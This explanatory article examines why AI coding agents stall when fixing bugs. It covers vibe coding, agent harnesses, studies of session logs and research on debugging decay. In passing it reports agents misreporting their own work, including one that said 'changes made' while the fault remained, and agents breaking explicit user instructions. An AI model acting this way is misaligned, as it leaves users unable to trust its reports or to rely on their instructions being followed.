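# Why AI coding agents get stuck when fixing bugs, and which tools get them out

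## What is vibe coding, and what happens in a debugging loop?

In vibe coding, a person builds software by telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do, trying out the result and asking for changes, while reading little or none of the code. The model is a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text in response to text. It usually works as part of a coding agent, which lets it read and edit files, run commands and use the output to decide what to do next. When something in the program fails, the person reports the failure and the agent changes the code. Each change, together with a check of the result, is a fix attempt. A series of fix attempts at the same bug is a debugging loop, and the loop has stalled when further attempts bring no progress.

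### Where the term comes from

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025, which Fowler (2026) reprints in full in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy describes dictating requests to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, and accepting every change without reading the diffs (the listings of changed lines). He pastes error messages back in with no comment, and "usually that fixes it". When it doesn't, he works around the bug or asks for "random changes until it goes away". He considered this approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

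So the stalled debugging loop was there from the start, as a minor nuisance. It could be minor because, as Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, an expert can let the model run until something goes wrong, repair the code by hand and carry on. Someone who can't program can't do this. A year later, in a post reprinted in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy recalled that the models of early 2025 were mostly good for fun projects and demos, where the method "almost worked".

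People soon began to use the term for any code that an AI writes. Merriam-Webster listed it in March 2025 and Collins made it Word of the Year that November, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2025 that somebody who has reviewed, tested and understood all the code is merely "using an LLM as a typing assistant". Fowler makes the same distinction and calls the supervised kind agentic programming. Even so, people still use the term loosely. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that it is a "suitcase term" covering everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined engineering process. Bonifacic (2026), in the Engadget article *What Is Vibe Coding And Why Does It Get So Much Hate?*, writes that vibe coding is more about letting AI deal with hiccups than about letting it build software from scratch, which is close to the reverse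 of what Karpathy described.

Researchers also define vibe coding in different ways. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and non-academic sources and found six conceptions of the term. Its own minimum definition requires only that a person state the intent mainly in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. Its stricter definition, after Karpathy, adds that the person skips most line-by-line review and judges the code by how the program behaves. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) instead studied videos of people who described their own activity as vibe coding. These people were experienced programmers who skimmed the diffs and sometimes edited the code themselves. Findings about them may not carry over to users who never open a file. The difference is large for debugging, because a user who doesn't read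 code can judge a fix only by trying the program or taking the agent's word for it.

### How a coding agent works

An LLM on its own turns text into more text. It can't open a file or start a program. The harness does that: it is the program around the model that supplies the tools and the instructions and keeps the record of the session. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known ones. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the working cycle of Codex, and it runs like this:

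1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call, a few facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's message.
2. The model processes the whole prompt and writes a response, which is either a request for a tool call ("run this command") or a message to the user.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
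4. This goes on, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Control then returns to the user.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run for a request such as "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the resulting output at each step.

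The cycle ends when the model writes a closing message, and the basic cycle doesn't separately test whether that message is true. The agent often runs checks first, but it chooses them itself. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* says the agent "hands back something it believes works" and the user then checks it by hand.

Apart from its general training, a model has only its context to work from when it produces its next step: instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened, and the output of commands. Many projects also have a context file, with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains that LLMs are stateless, meaning that every call starts from a blank slate, so the harness has to replay the entire conversation each time. The agent seems to "remember" its last fix attempt because that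 attempt is in the replayed text.

That text has a length limit because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the prompt and response can contain together in one call. Each step adds to the prompt, so a long debugging session full of error logs can fill the window. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a much shorter version. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Long conversations may also affect the model's work well before the window is full. A new session starts without the old conversation, so the agent can use what it found earlier only if someone, or the harness, wrote it down where the agent will read it.

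### What the agent can see of the running program

By default, Claude Code can access the project's files, the command line and the project's history in git, the tool most programmers use to record versions of their code. The agent can start the program, read its logs and run its tests, but it needs an extension to work in a web browser. Without one, an agent building a website can confirm that the server sends a page but miss that a picture covers the "Buy" button. The agent also can't read the values inside a running program until a tool reports them as text.

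Users often fill this gap by hand. Sarkar and Drosos watched one programmer copy error messages from the browser's console (the panel that shows a web page's errors) into the chat with the words "Please fix it". The messages gave the agent some information about the fault. Geng and colleagues observed students who sometimes wrote only "it's still not working", from which the agent could learn that its last attempt had failed but not how.

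### An invented session

Suppose someone has vibe-coded a small online shop whose login and checkout pages both use a function, `clean_email`, to strip stray spaces from email addresses. The login page cleans both the address a customer types and the address on file, then compares them. The checkout page cleans the address on file and asks a payment company for the card saved under that address. The shop's owner has never looked at any of this code.

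A customer has signed up as Anna@Example.com. On Monday she tries to log in as anna@example.com and gets an error saying that there is no such user. The owner pastes her complaint into a session. The agent reads the login page and `clean_email` and sees that the comparison is case-sensitive. It changes `clean_email` to also convert every address to lower case, checks that the two spellings now match, and reports that login is fixed. The agent knows only the complaint, the contents of two files and the output of its own check. It assumes that no other page needs the capitals and doesn't search for other uses of `clean_email`, which would have turned up the checkout page. The owner tries the login, which works, and closes the session.

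On Tuesday Anna can't pay. The shop now looks up her card under anna@example.com, but the payment company has it only under Anna@Example.com and treats the two spellings as different customers. The owner opens a new session and pastes in the error, "customer not found". The agent reads the checkout page and `clean_email`, and the error shows that the payment company needs the original spelling. But Monday's conversation isn't in the agent's context, the agent never saved Monday's check as a test, and no comment in the code explains the lowercasing. The agent treats the lowercasing as a mistake, removes it, repeats the lookup, finds the card and correctly reports that payments are fixed.

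On Wednesday Anna can't log in. The owner writes, "Login is broken again," but the earlier events aren't in the agent's context. The agent sees a case-sensitive login page and an obvious one-line fix, which is the same fix as Monday's.

Each change removed the fault the agent could see but caused a regression, breaking something that had worked before. The right repair is to ignore capitals when comparing addresses at login and preserve them when asking for the card. An agent needs both facts in its context at the same time to see why this repair is right.

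### Three ways of being stuck

Siddeeq and colleagues found information about how sessions unfold in 96 sources, and 49 of those describe repeated prompting and patching that doesn't converge on a solution. This count of reports doesn't measure how often real sessions stall. The description of repeated prompting and patching covers at least three situations, all of which users call "stuck".

Sometimes the agent keeps trying the same fix without ever getting rid of the bug, even temporarily. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents in use at Meta. Their signs of a loop include making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row and repeatedly editing the same file. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) analyses sessions in which programmers repaired bugs with an LLM's help and submitted the results to an automatic verifier. In a number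 of sessions, the model guessed the wrong repair, the verifier rejected it, and the programmer kept trying further corrections, usually without understanding the cause any better after several rounds. Some submitted small variations of the rejected answer. Varying the repair is unlikely to help if the diagnosis is wrong, however plausible each variation looks.

Anna's shop is stuck in another way. It has two bugs, and fixing either one brings back the other. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) documents a real case from AIDE, an agent that writes machine-learning programs by repeatedly debugging and improving its own earlier versions. One version fixed bug A and introduced bug B, and the next fixed B and reintroduced A. This happened because AIDE's repair prompt covered only the faulty version immediately before, so the context didn't include the earlier failure. A harness that replays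 the whole conversation keeps that failure in context, at least until it compacts the conversation or the user opens a new session. Two agents working on one project can cause a similar problem. A participant in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), who used Claude in Cursor alongside GitHub Copilot, said that "one undoes or misreads what the other did".

A debugging loop can also be a growing chain of regressions, in which the reported bug stays fixed but the fix breaks something else, and repairing that breaks a third thing. Fowler attributes this partly to chance, because an LLM's output varies and a request for one change can easily introduce errors in code that should have stayed the same. *Position* (2025), a position paper on vibe coding, describes a more structural cause, in which the model changes one part of the code without carrying the change through to the rest. In its example,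 a user interface gains a new state that other parts of the program don't handle, so the program crashes when it reaches that state. Both explanations seem plausible, but neither Fowler nor *Position* measures how much of the trouble each accounts for.

A chain is harder to recognise than an alternation, because every complaint is new and each fix looks like progress. The shop's bugs could also have formed a chain. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent had restored the lower case and kept payments working by making the checkout page ask for a card number at every purchase instead of looking up a saved one. Login and payment would both have worked, but the refund page would have failed next if it sends money back to the saved card.

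## How often do real sessions run into trouble?

Anna's shop is an invented example. No published study seems to have counted how many real vibe-coding sessions end in a stalled debugging loop, but researchers have counted related events: user messages that object to the agent's work, messages that report a failed fix, and agent runs that repeat the same steps without progress. Their figures vary from about 2% to about 50%, mostly because the studies count different things.

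Most of the data come from two tools that save programmers' conversations with AI models alongside their code. SpecStory exports chats from editors such as Cursor and from command-line agents. Entire records agent sessions and links each one to the resulting commits (sets of changes saved in git). Some users keep these logs in public repositories, which are project folders anyone can read online, and researchers collect them from there. These users are volunteers who know how to use git. The data leave out people working on private company code and probably most people who have never programmed.

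### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University project, is a collection of sessions recorded with Entire. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from a single repository, where Entire's own developers work.

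The project counts a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, which was true of 41.1% of sessions. The share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. But an agent can write all the code while the user reads every line of it. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type, both overall and among the vibe-coding sessions (36.7% of them), was the "expert nitpicker", who gives precise technical corrections, so many users in those sessions weren't vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

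Another model classified each prompt as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the work had failed. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, about half in total. The rate hardly depended on how much of the code the agent wrote, but it was 74% for work on user interfaces, where an agent often can't see the result.

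Users push back much more often than agents get stuck. One objection followed by a successful fix is ordinary work, and some objections aren't about a mistake. For example, the classifier's instructions give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction. The classifier's labels also differed from human annotators' labels on about one prompt in five when the only choices were pushback and no pushback.

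Debugging accounted for 12.1% of prompts. The true share is probably higher, because a model labeled each prompt without the conversation around it. A message like "still the same" is ambiguous on its own, and the model labeled almost a third of prompts "other".

Most sessions still seem to have ended reasonably well. A language model rated each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% received 50 or more. That threshold is lenient, since a session scores 50 to 69 if the agent made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, they mostly found that the user had interrupted before the agent delivered anything, or that the agent had done something unrelated to the request. In one session that scored 10, though, the agent was clearly stuck in a loop and kept changing the wrong animation setting despite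 the user's corrections.

The worst stalls may be missing from the dataset, because if a user gives up and discards everything the agent did, there is no commit and the log stays private. Nobody knows what share of sessions is missing for this reason, but Baumann and colleagues calculated how much they could lower the average rating, which is 73.2 in the data. If the missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

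People do give up, at least with general chatbots. One participant in *MonitrLLM* (2026) wrote after a long coding session that "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped". Participants reported whether their own chats had failed, and failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for successful ones.

In sessions that led to commits, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the commit. Users deleted most of the rest. In vibe-coding sessions the committed share was 65.0%, either because the code was better or because users checked it less. The overall share was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, from April 2026. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because the newer version also covers more than three times as many repositories and a wider mix of agents.

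Vibe coding also cost more per line than the other ways of working. The costs and times below are medians, from sessions that could be matched clearly to a commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of all sessions | Cost per 100 committed lines | Time per 100 committed lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, over 99% (vibe coding) | 41.1% | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
| Agent and human together | 33.9% | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
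| Human only, with the agent as adviser | 25.0% | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

Repeated fix attempts would produce this pattern, because each attempt uses up tokens and adds few lines to the final commit. But so would an agent that spends a long time reading the project before it writes anything, and the totals don't separate the two. The time figures also leave out any work the user did before or after the session. (Vibe-coded commits introduced more security flaws per line as well.)

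### What the complaints are about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in more detail, using 20,574 sessions: 14,789 from SpecStory and 5,785 from the early version of SWE-chat. Because the two studies share some data, their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected in a later message, and the model had to quote the relevant messages as evidence. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and rejected almost half of the 29,896 episodes, leaving 16,118. Most often, it rejected an episode because the first pass had faulted the agent for not doing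 something it might have done outside the logged conversation. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

By this method, code editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user message, about one in every eight messages. Command-line sessions had 0.051, about one in twenty. Most of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, where users pushed back in over 40% of turns, so most pushback doesn't count as a separate episode. Several complaints about the same problem count as one episode, and a user's change of mind shouldn't count at all.

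Most episodes weren't about bugs. In 38% of them, the agent broke an explicit instruction, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted. The agent wrote faulty code in 18% and misdiagnosed a technical problem in 12%, and it also often misreported the state of its own work. (An episode can have more than one label.)

Wrong diagnoses are the most relevant to stalled loops, because a fix aimed at the wrong cause is likely to fail. In one session, a website failed to build because of warnings in certain source files. The agent replied that those files no longer existed and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors about the same files. Following the agent's diagnosis, they then cleared caches and created placeholder files. Tang and colleagues attributed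 41% of wrong diagnoses to the agent settling on a plausible explanation before it had looked at enough of the project.

Context loss, where the agent fails to carry something forward from earlier in the conversation, was named as a cause in only 4.3% of episodes. That figure is weaker evidence against blaming long conversations than it seems, because some cases of context loss may have been counted elsewhere. The largest category, at 36.5%, was failure to follow a clear instruction. It is a residual category, and an annotator could reasonably use it when a model overlooks an instruction from fifty messages ago. The cause wasn't clear from the log in another 26.9% of episodes overall, and in about half of those involving faulty code. Even the two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

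The harness can also cause the trouble, and neither the user nor a researcher reading the log would easily spot it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of a bug the company introduced into Claude Code on 26 March 2026. The harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". Both log studies cover that period.

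### Who fixes it, and what happens next

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the conversation for only 9.33% of more than 16,000 episodes. In 91.49% of these resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 5.52% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself on its own in the remaining 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

An episode enters the data only if the developer complained, so an agent that breaks something, sees a failing test and repairs it before reporting back doesn't appear. The low share of self-corrections therefore doesn't show that agents almost never notice their own errors. That share rises to 20% where the machine gives an immediate error message, as it does for a malformed command. People are also more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix works, so the 9.33% doesn't mean that nine out of ten problems remained unsolved.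 The figures do show that once a problem has reached the user, it's nearly always the user who prompts the repair.

Trouble also tends to carry over from one session to the next. The probability that a session had at least one episode was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 if it didn't. If the overall rate was fairly steady, these figures imply that roughly four sessions in ten contained an episode.

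This kind of carry-over could come from an unsolved bug that the user brings back the next day. It could also come from a difficult project or a user who complains a lot, since either would raise the rate in every session of that repository. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Faulty code did recur more often than chance would predict. Among pairs of neighbouring sessions that both had trouble, it was 1.61 times as likely in the second session if it had occurred in the first. An unsolved bug could explain that, but so could a project whose code is hard to work with.

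The rate of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, by about eight per 1,000 messages every month. Better models probably explain a large part of the decline. Part of it also comes from a change in the data, because command-line sessions have a lower rate and make up more of the later months. Over the same period, faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of episodes and broken instructions a growing share, both in editors and on the command line. If this has continued, failed bug fixes are becoming a smaller part of what users complain about.

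SWE-chat, which continues to September 2026, shows no similar fall in pushback. The rate stayed roughly level from January onwards, although models improved a lot in those months. Users may have given the better agents harder work.

### Counting failed fixes and loops

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same group, comes closest to counting failed fix attempts as users experience them. The researchers used a language model to label 74,998 user messages from 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, dated September 2024 to March 2026. Users reported something broken in 24.0% of messages. In 3.76% of all messages, or about one in six of those reports, they said that an earlier fix hadn't worked, often in a few words such as "still stuck".

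These messages were about four times as common in sessions with at least four user messages (4.21%) as in shorter ones (1.06%). Some of that difference is inevitable, because a user needs a second message to say that a fix has failed. The overall share of 3.76% could come from many sessions in which one fix failed and the next succeeded, or from a few stalled loops in which ten fixes failed in a row.

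The same study grouped the 4,864 longer sessions by their sequence of message types. One group, which the researchers called failure-driven debugging, consisted mainly of failure reports. It made up 19.9% of the longer sessions, or about 8% of all 11,579 sessions. These percentages are approximate because the groups weren't sharply separated. They also don't measure how many sessions got stuck, because a session can consist entirely of debugging and still solve one bug after another.

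Nanda and colleagues used a language model to look for loops in about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of real use at Meta, and found them in 5.21% of the trajectories. In a comparison of two models, the newer one, Claude Opus 4.5, looped more often (3.59%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.18%).

This figure also only approximates how often debugging stalls. The definition covers any repetition without progress, so it includes an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file even when there is no bug to fix. It can miss a user who returns five times with the same bug and gets a different wrong fix each time, because the agent's actions don't look repetitive. The users were also Meta's own developers, who can step in when an agent goes wrong. The rate could be a good deal higher than 5% among people who can't read code, but nobody has measured it.

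### What people report about their own sessions

Written accounts cover some people the logs miss, including beginners and people who gave up. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, forum threads, articles and similar sources, and found 132 passages about what vibe coding was like. Of these, 64% described instant success and flow, 13% a struggle with prompts, and 11% code that broke down or an abandoned project. Some of those struggles took dozens or even hundreds of attempts.

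The percentages are shares of passages, so they don't mean that 11% of vibe coders abandon their projects. One article can supply several passages, and some passages come from journalists describing other people. Somebody who builds an app in an afternoon also has more reason to write about it than somebody who gets stuck and gives up. The sources date from 2025 or earlier, so the models were weaker than today's. The newer review by Siddeeq and colleagues, which has the same limits, found 29 sources in which a session lost momentum because of failures, misunderstandings or trouble with the tools.

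A few signed accounts give more detail, but they are anecdotes and don't show how often sessions run into trouble. In AI Weekender's *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood*, a newsletter post from May 2026, Claudia Ng describes making a small change to a web app in Cursor. All the tests passed, but something else in the app had broken. Ng asked the model to fix it. It returned the message "changes made", but the fault remained. After several more rounds, Ng abandoned the change and restored the earlier version. A week later, in *When Your Coding Agent Says Done (And Isn't)*, Ng (2026) added that hours of rephrasing prompts and supplying more context had often led to the same broken output and had sometimes made the session worse.

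People who can't program have fewer ways to get unstuck. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, examined eighteen public accounts of work with AI tools. One is by Colban, who started with no programming experience and rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. Another is by Sajor, who has a background in graphic design and kept pasting error messages back in unchanged because the tool's explanations of its fixes were no use to her. According to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a non-professional in Chou and colleagues' study of livestreamed vibe coding pasted in 31 error messages in a row, which may be the longest such run on record.

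Technical experience doesn't prevent this either. Zimin, a development manager whose account is also in Sato's collection, published a log of 195 prompts, so the account can be checked. In one bug, the selected item in a list was deselected whenever the user clicked on a neighbouring panel. Zimin sent nine messages in a row about it. Seven were short reports that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the fault occurred, and the last said that it was fixed. The precise description came three messages before the end, and the message just before the successful fix contained nothing new, so it isn't clear that the description helped. Another bug in the log took eleven messages, nine of them almost identical.

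## Why does each further attempt at the same bug help less?

When a model fails to fix a bug, its next attempt is, on average, less likely to succeed than the failed one was. The two main explanations are decay and selection. Decay means that failed attempts make the model worse at fixing the bug, for example because it keeps building on a wrong idea. Selection means that the model fixes most of the easy bugs in the first attempt or two, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones, and the success rate falls even if the model works as well as ever. Starting fresh, by clearing the conversation and giving the model the problem again, may undo decay, but it doesn't make a hard bug easier.

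### The Debugging Decay Index

The best-known measurement comes from *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, June 2025), which tested 18 language models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model writes one function, and a set of tests checks whether the function is correct. If a model's first solution failed, the model had up to five more attempts to fix it.

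Adnan and Kuhn measured each attempt's effectiveness as the share of still-unsolved problems it solved. An attempt that solves 2 of 10 remaining problems scores 20%, however many problems the model solved before. They took this measure from *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), which describes an earlier repair system called PyCapsule.

They then fitted an exponential curve to each model's results:

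E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of the attempt, with the original solution as attempt 0. E₀ is the share of all 164 problems that the original solutions got right, and λ (lambda) is the decay rate. To find the point where effectiveness has dropped by θ per cent, set E(t) equal to (100 − θ)% of E₀ and solve for t:

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

The result is rarely a whole number, so Adnan and Kuhn round it up to the next attempt.

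The 16-billion-parameter model deepseek-coder-v2 solved 118 problems (72%) on the first try, and its λ is 0.97. For a 50% drop, t is ln(2)/0.97 = 0.71, which rounds up to attempt 1. For an 80% drop, t is ln(5)/0.97 = 1.66, which rounds up to attempt 2. At this rate, a curve that starts at 72% falls to 27% at attempt 1, 10% at attempt 2 and 4% at attempt 3. The five repair attempts together solved 20 of the 46 problems that the model first got wrong.

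PyCapsule had produced the same kind of curve on several benchmarks. GPT-4 gained almost nothing by the third attempt, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still made useful repairs at the fifth. Adnan and Kuhn also cite LDB, a system that shows the model a program's intermediate values. It improved by only 2.4% in total over the fifteen attempts after the fifth.

Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models "lose 60-80% of their debugging capability within just 2-3 attempts". The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (Scientific Reports, 2025), repeats the claim. In *Debugging Decay*, a newsletter post about vibe coding, Vaughan writes, "After one attempt, GPT-4 gets 50% worse at fixing your bug."

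The data don't support that reading. E₀ covers all 164 problems, whereas the effectiveness of attempt 1 covers only the problems the model has just failed. The comparison also mixes two tasks, writing a function and repairing one. GPT-4 solved 148 problems on the first try, which left 16. If it had then fixed 7 of those 16, its effectiveness would have roughly halved, from 90% to 44%, with no change in its programming ability. All of GPT-4's later results come from those 16 problems, and Adnan and Kuhn themselves rate the fit of its curve as poor.

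### A falling curve with no change in ability

Suppose a model tries to fix 1,000 bugs, 500 easy and 500 hard. Each attempt at an easy bug has a 60% chance of success, and each attempt at a hard bug has a 5% chance, no matter how many earlier attempts have failed.

| Attempt | Easy bugs left before it | Hard bugs left before it | Bugs it fixes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 325 | 0.33 |
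| 2 | 200 | 475 | 144 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 80 | 451 | 71 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 32 | 429 | 41 | 0.09 |

By the fourth attempt, 93% of the remaining bugs are hard, and the success rate has fallen by almost three quarters.

These four rates also lie almost exactly on an exponential curve, with a λ of about 0.43 and an R² above 0.99 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). According to the formula, the model would lose half its effectiveness by two attempts after the first, and 80% by four. So a good exponential fit isn't evidence of decay.

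Over enough attempts the two curves would separate, because an exponential curve falls to zero, while the success rate in this example levels off at 0.05, when almost only hard bugs remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents a related pattern in repeated independent attempts at maths problems and at getting past AI models' safeguards. On each problem, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as a constant chance of success implies. The average over all problems shrank more slowly, because the hardest ones kept it high. Toby Ord describes the same effect in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where a mixture of constant failure rates looks like a single falling one. Five repair attempts on a few dozen leftover problems are too few to tell the two curves apart.

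Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proves that selection always works in this direction, provided that each task keeps a fixed chance of success and the attempts are independent. Let μ be the average chance of success among the tasks still unsolved before an attempt, and V the variance of those chances, which measures how much they differ. After the attempt, the average among the tasks that remain is

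μ − V / (1 − μ)

In the example, μ is 0.325 and V is 0.0756, so the next success rate is 0.325 − 0.0756/0.675 = 0.213, as in the table. The success rate falls unless V is zero, which happens only if all the remaining tasks are equally hard.

Huang then applied the idea to real results from GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) in OpenHands, an open-source harness, on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real issues from Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The agent attempted each issue four times, starting each time from the original prompt and files. Huang calculated how many issues the agent would have solved with one, two, three or four attempts, averaging over every possible order of the runs.

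The first attempt solved 59.7% of the issues. The second solved about 16% of those still unsolved, the third 7% and the fourth 5%. None of this fall can be due to decay, because no run had any information about the others, and each run was counted as the first attempt as often as the fourth. The drop from the first attempt to the second is steeper than on deepseek-coder-v2's curve. The first attempt cost $0.70 per solved issue, but each additional solved issue cost about $3 at the second attempt, $7 at the third and $10 at the fourth.

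PyCapsule's results also fit selection well. Its repair prompt contains only the problem, the latest failed solution and its error message, so the fifth repair prompt holds no more failed attempts than the first. A growing history of failed attempts therefore can't be why later attempts help less, though the code could still get worse from one attempt to the next. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the stronger models fix more in the early attempts and leave "fewer tractable problems for later iterations".

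It's easy to mistake difficulty for decline in other data too. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, which can make long runs look harmful. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared the trajectories of coding agents and found that, across all tasks, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But the successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

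### The fresh-start experiment

If selection were the only cause and each attempt were independent of the last, a fresh start would not change the chance of fixing a given bug. Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment therefore helps distinguish between the explanations.

They gave nine models the same budget as before, six attempts in total, but cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem statement. In one version they did this at the attempt where the formula predicts a 50% loss of effectiveness, and in the other at the attempt where it predicts an 80% loss. (The paper's text mentions six models, but its results cover nine.) These are the percentages of problems solved:

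| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| deepseek-coder-v2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
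| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

All nine models did better with a fresh start at the 80% point. At the 50% point, seven improved and two got slightly worse, each by a single problem out of 164. Several of the gains are just as small and could be due to chance, since each model has only one figure per condition, with no margin of error. But Llama 3.1 solved 16 more problems, Mistral 14 more and deepseek-coder-v2 13 more, all without extra attempts, and selection alone doesn't explain gains that large.

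These results still don't prove that ability decays with each failure. Perhaps the models are equally bad at every repair, because a repair prompt ties them to a program that may rest on the wrong approach. If so, writing the function again from scratch would give them a new chance at any point in the loop. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing fresh starts at many different points, including restarting after every failure. Adnan and Kuhn tried two points per model, only one or two attempts apart.

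For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the formula finds a good moment to restart. Adnan and Kuhn credit "strategic timing", but they didn't test a fresh start at an arbitrary moment. Jain and Vedam (2026) explain in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that restarting raises the chance of success only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one. They prove that a record of failures can't always show which is more likely, because an agent one step from finishing a slow solution can leave the same record as an agent that will never finish. An average curve over many bugs doesn't show this for a particular bug either.

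### Newer models and whole repositories

The numbers in the index are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Most of the 18 models were small, and some were already old in 2025. Three of the fitted curves matched the data poorly. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved everything within about two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve. Adnan and Kuhn also note that λ and the cut-offs depend on the set of problems, and a one-function problem with ready-made tests is much simpler than a bug somewhere in a whole project.

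*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) comes closest to repeating the measurement. It gave seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, up to four repair attempts on HumanEval. The models' initial solutions failed 229 times in total. Each repair attempt fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures: 34%, then 14%, 12% and 4%. As in PyCapsule, each repair prompt contained only the latest failed version and its error.

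Arimbur also tested whether four of the models did better by repairing their code or by writing five independent solutions from scratch. Writing from scratch was better for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%), which also gained most from fresh starts in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment. Repair was better for the larger Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and for Llama 4 Scout, and the methods tied for Qwen3 32B. The comparison is rough because the models' word choice was more random when they wrote from scratch, but it suggests that working from failed code mainly hurts weak models.

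A much larger difference appears in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), which tested programs for controlling a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model from 2024, had up to five more tries at each of 252 failures. It recovered from 68.3% of them by writing new programs, and from 85.3% when the prompt also included some short advice. When the prompt contained similar advice but also showed the failed program and asked for an edit, the model recovered from only 21.4%. The edited programs tended to stay close to the failed ones. Because the prompt both showed the failed program and asked for an edit, the experiment doesn't show which change lowered the recovery rate.

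Models don't always stay close to their earlier code, though. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models given up to three revisions passed more tests, mostly by changing more of the program, but their edits didn't become more precise. A repair that rewrites much of the code is already partly a new attempt, so starting over helps less.

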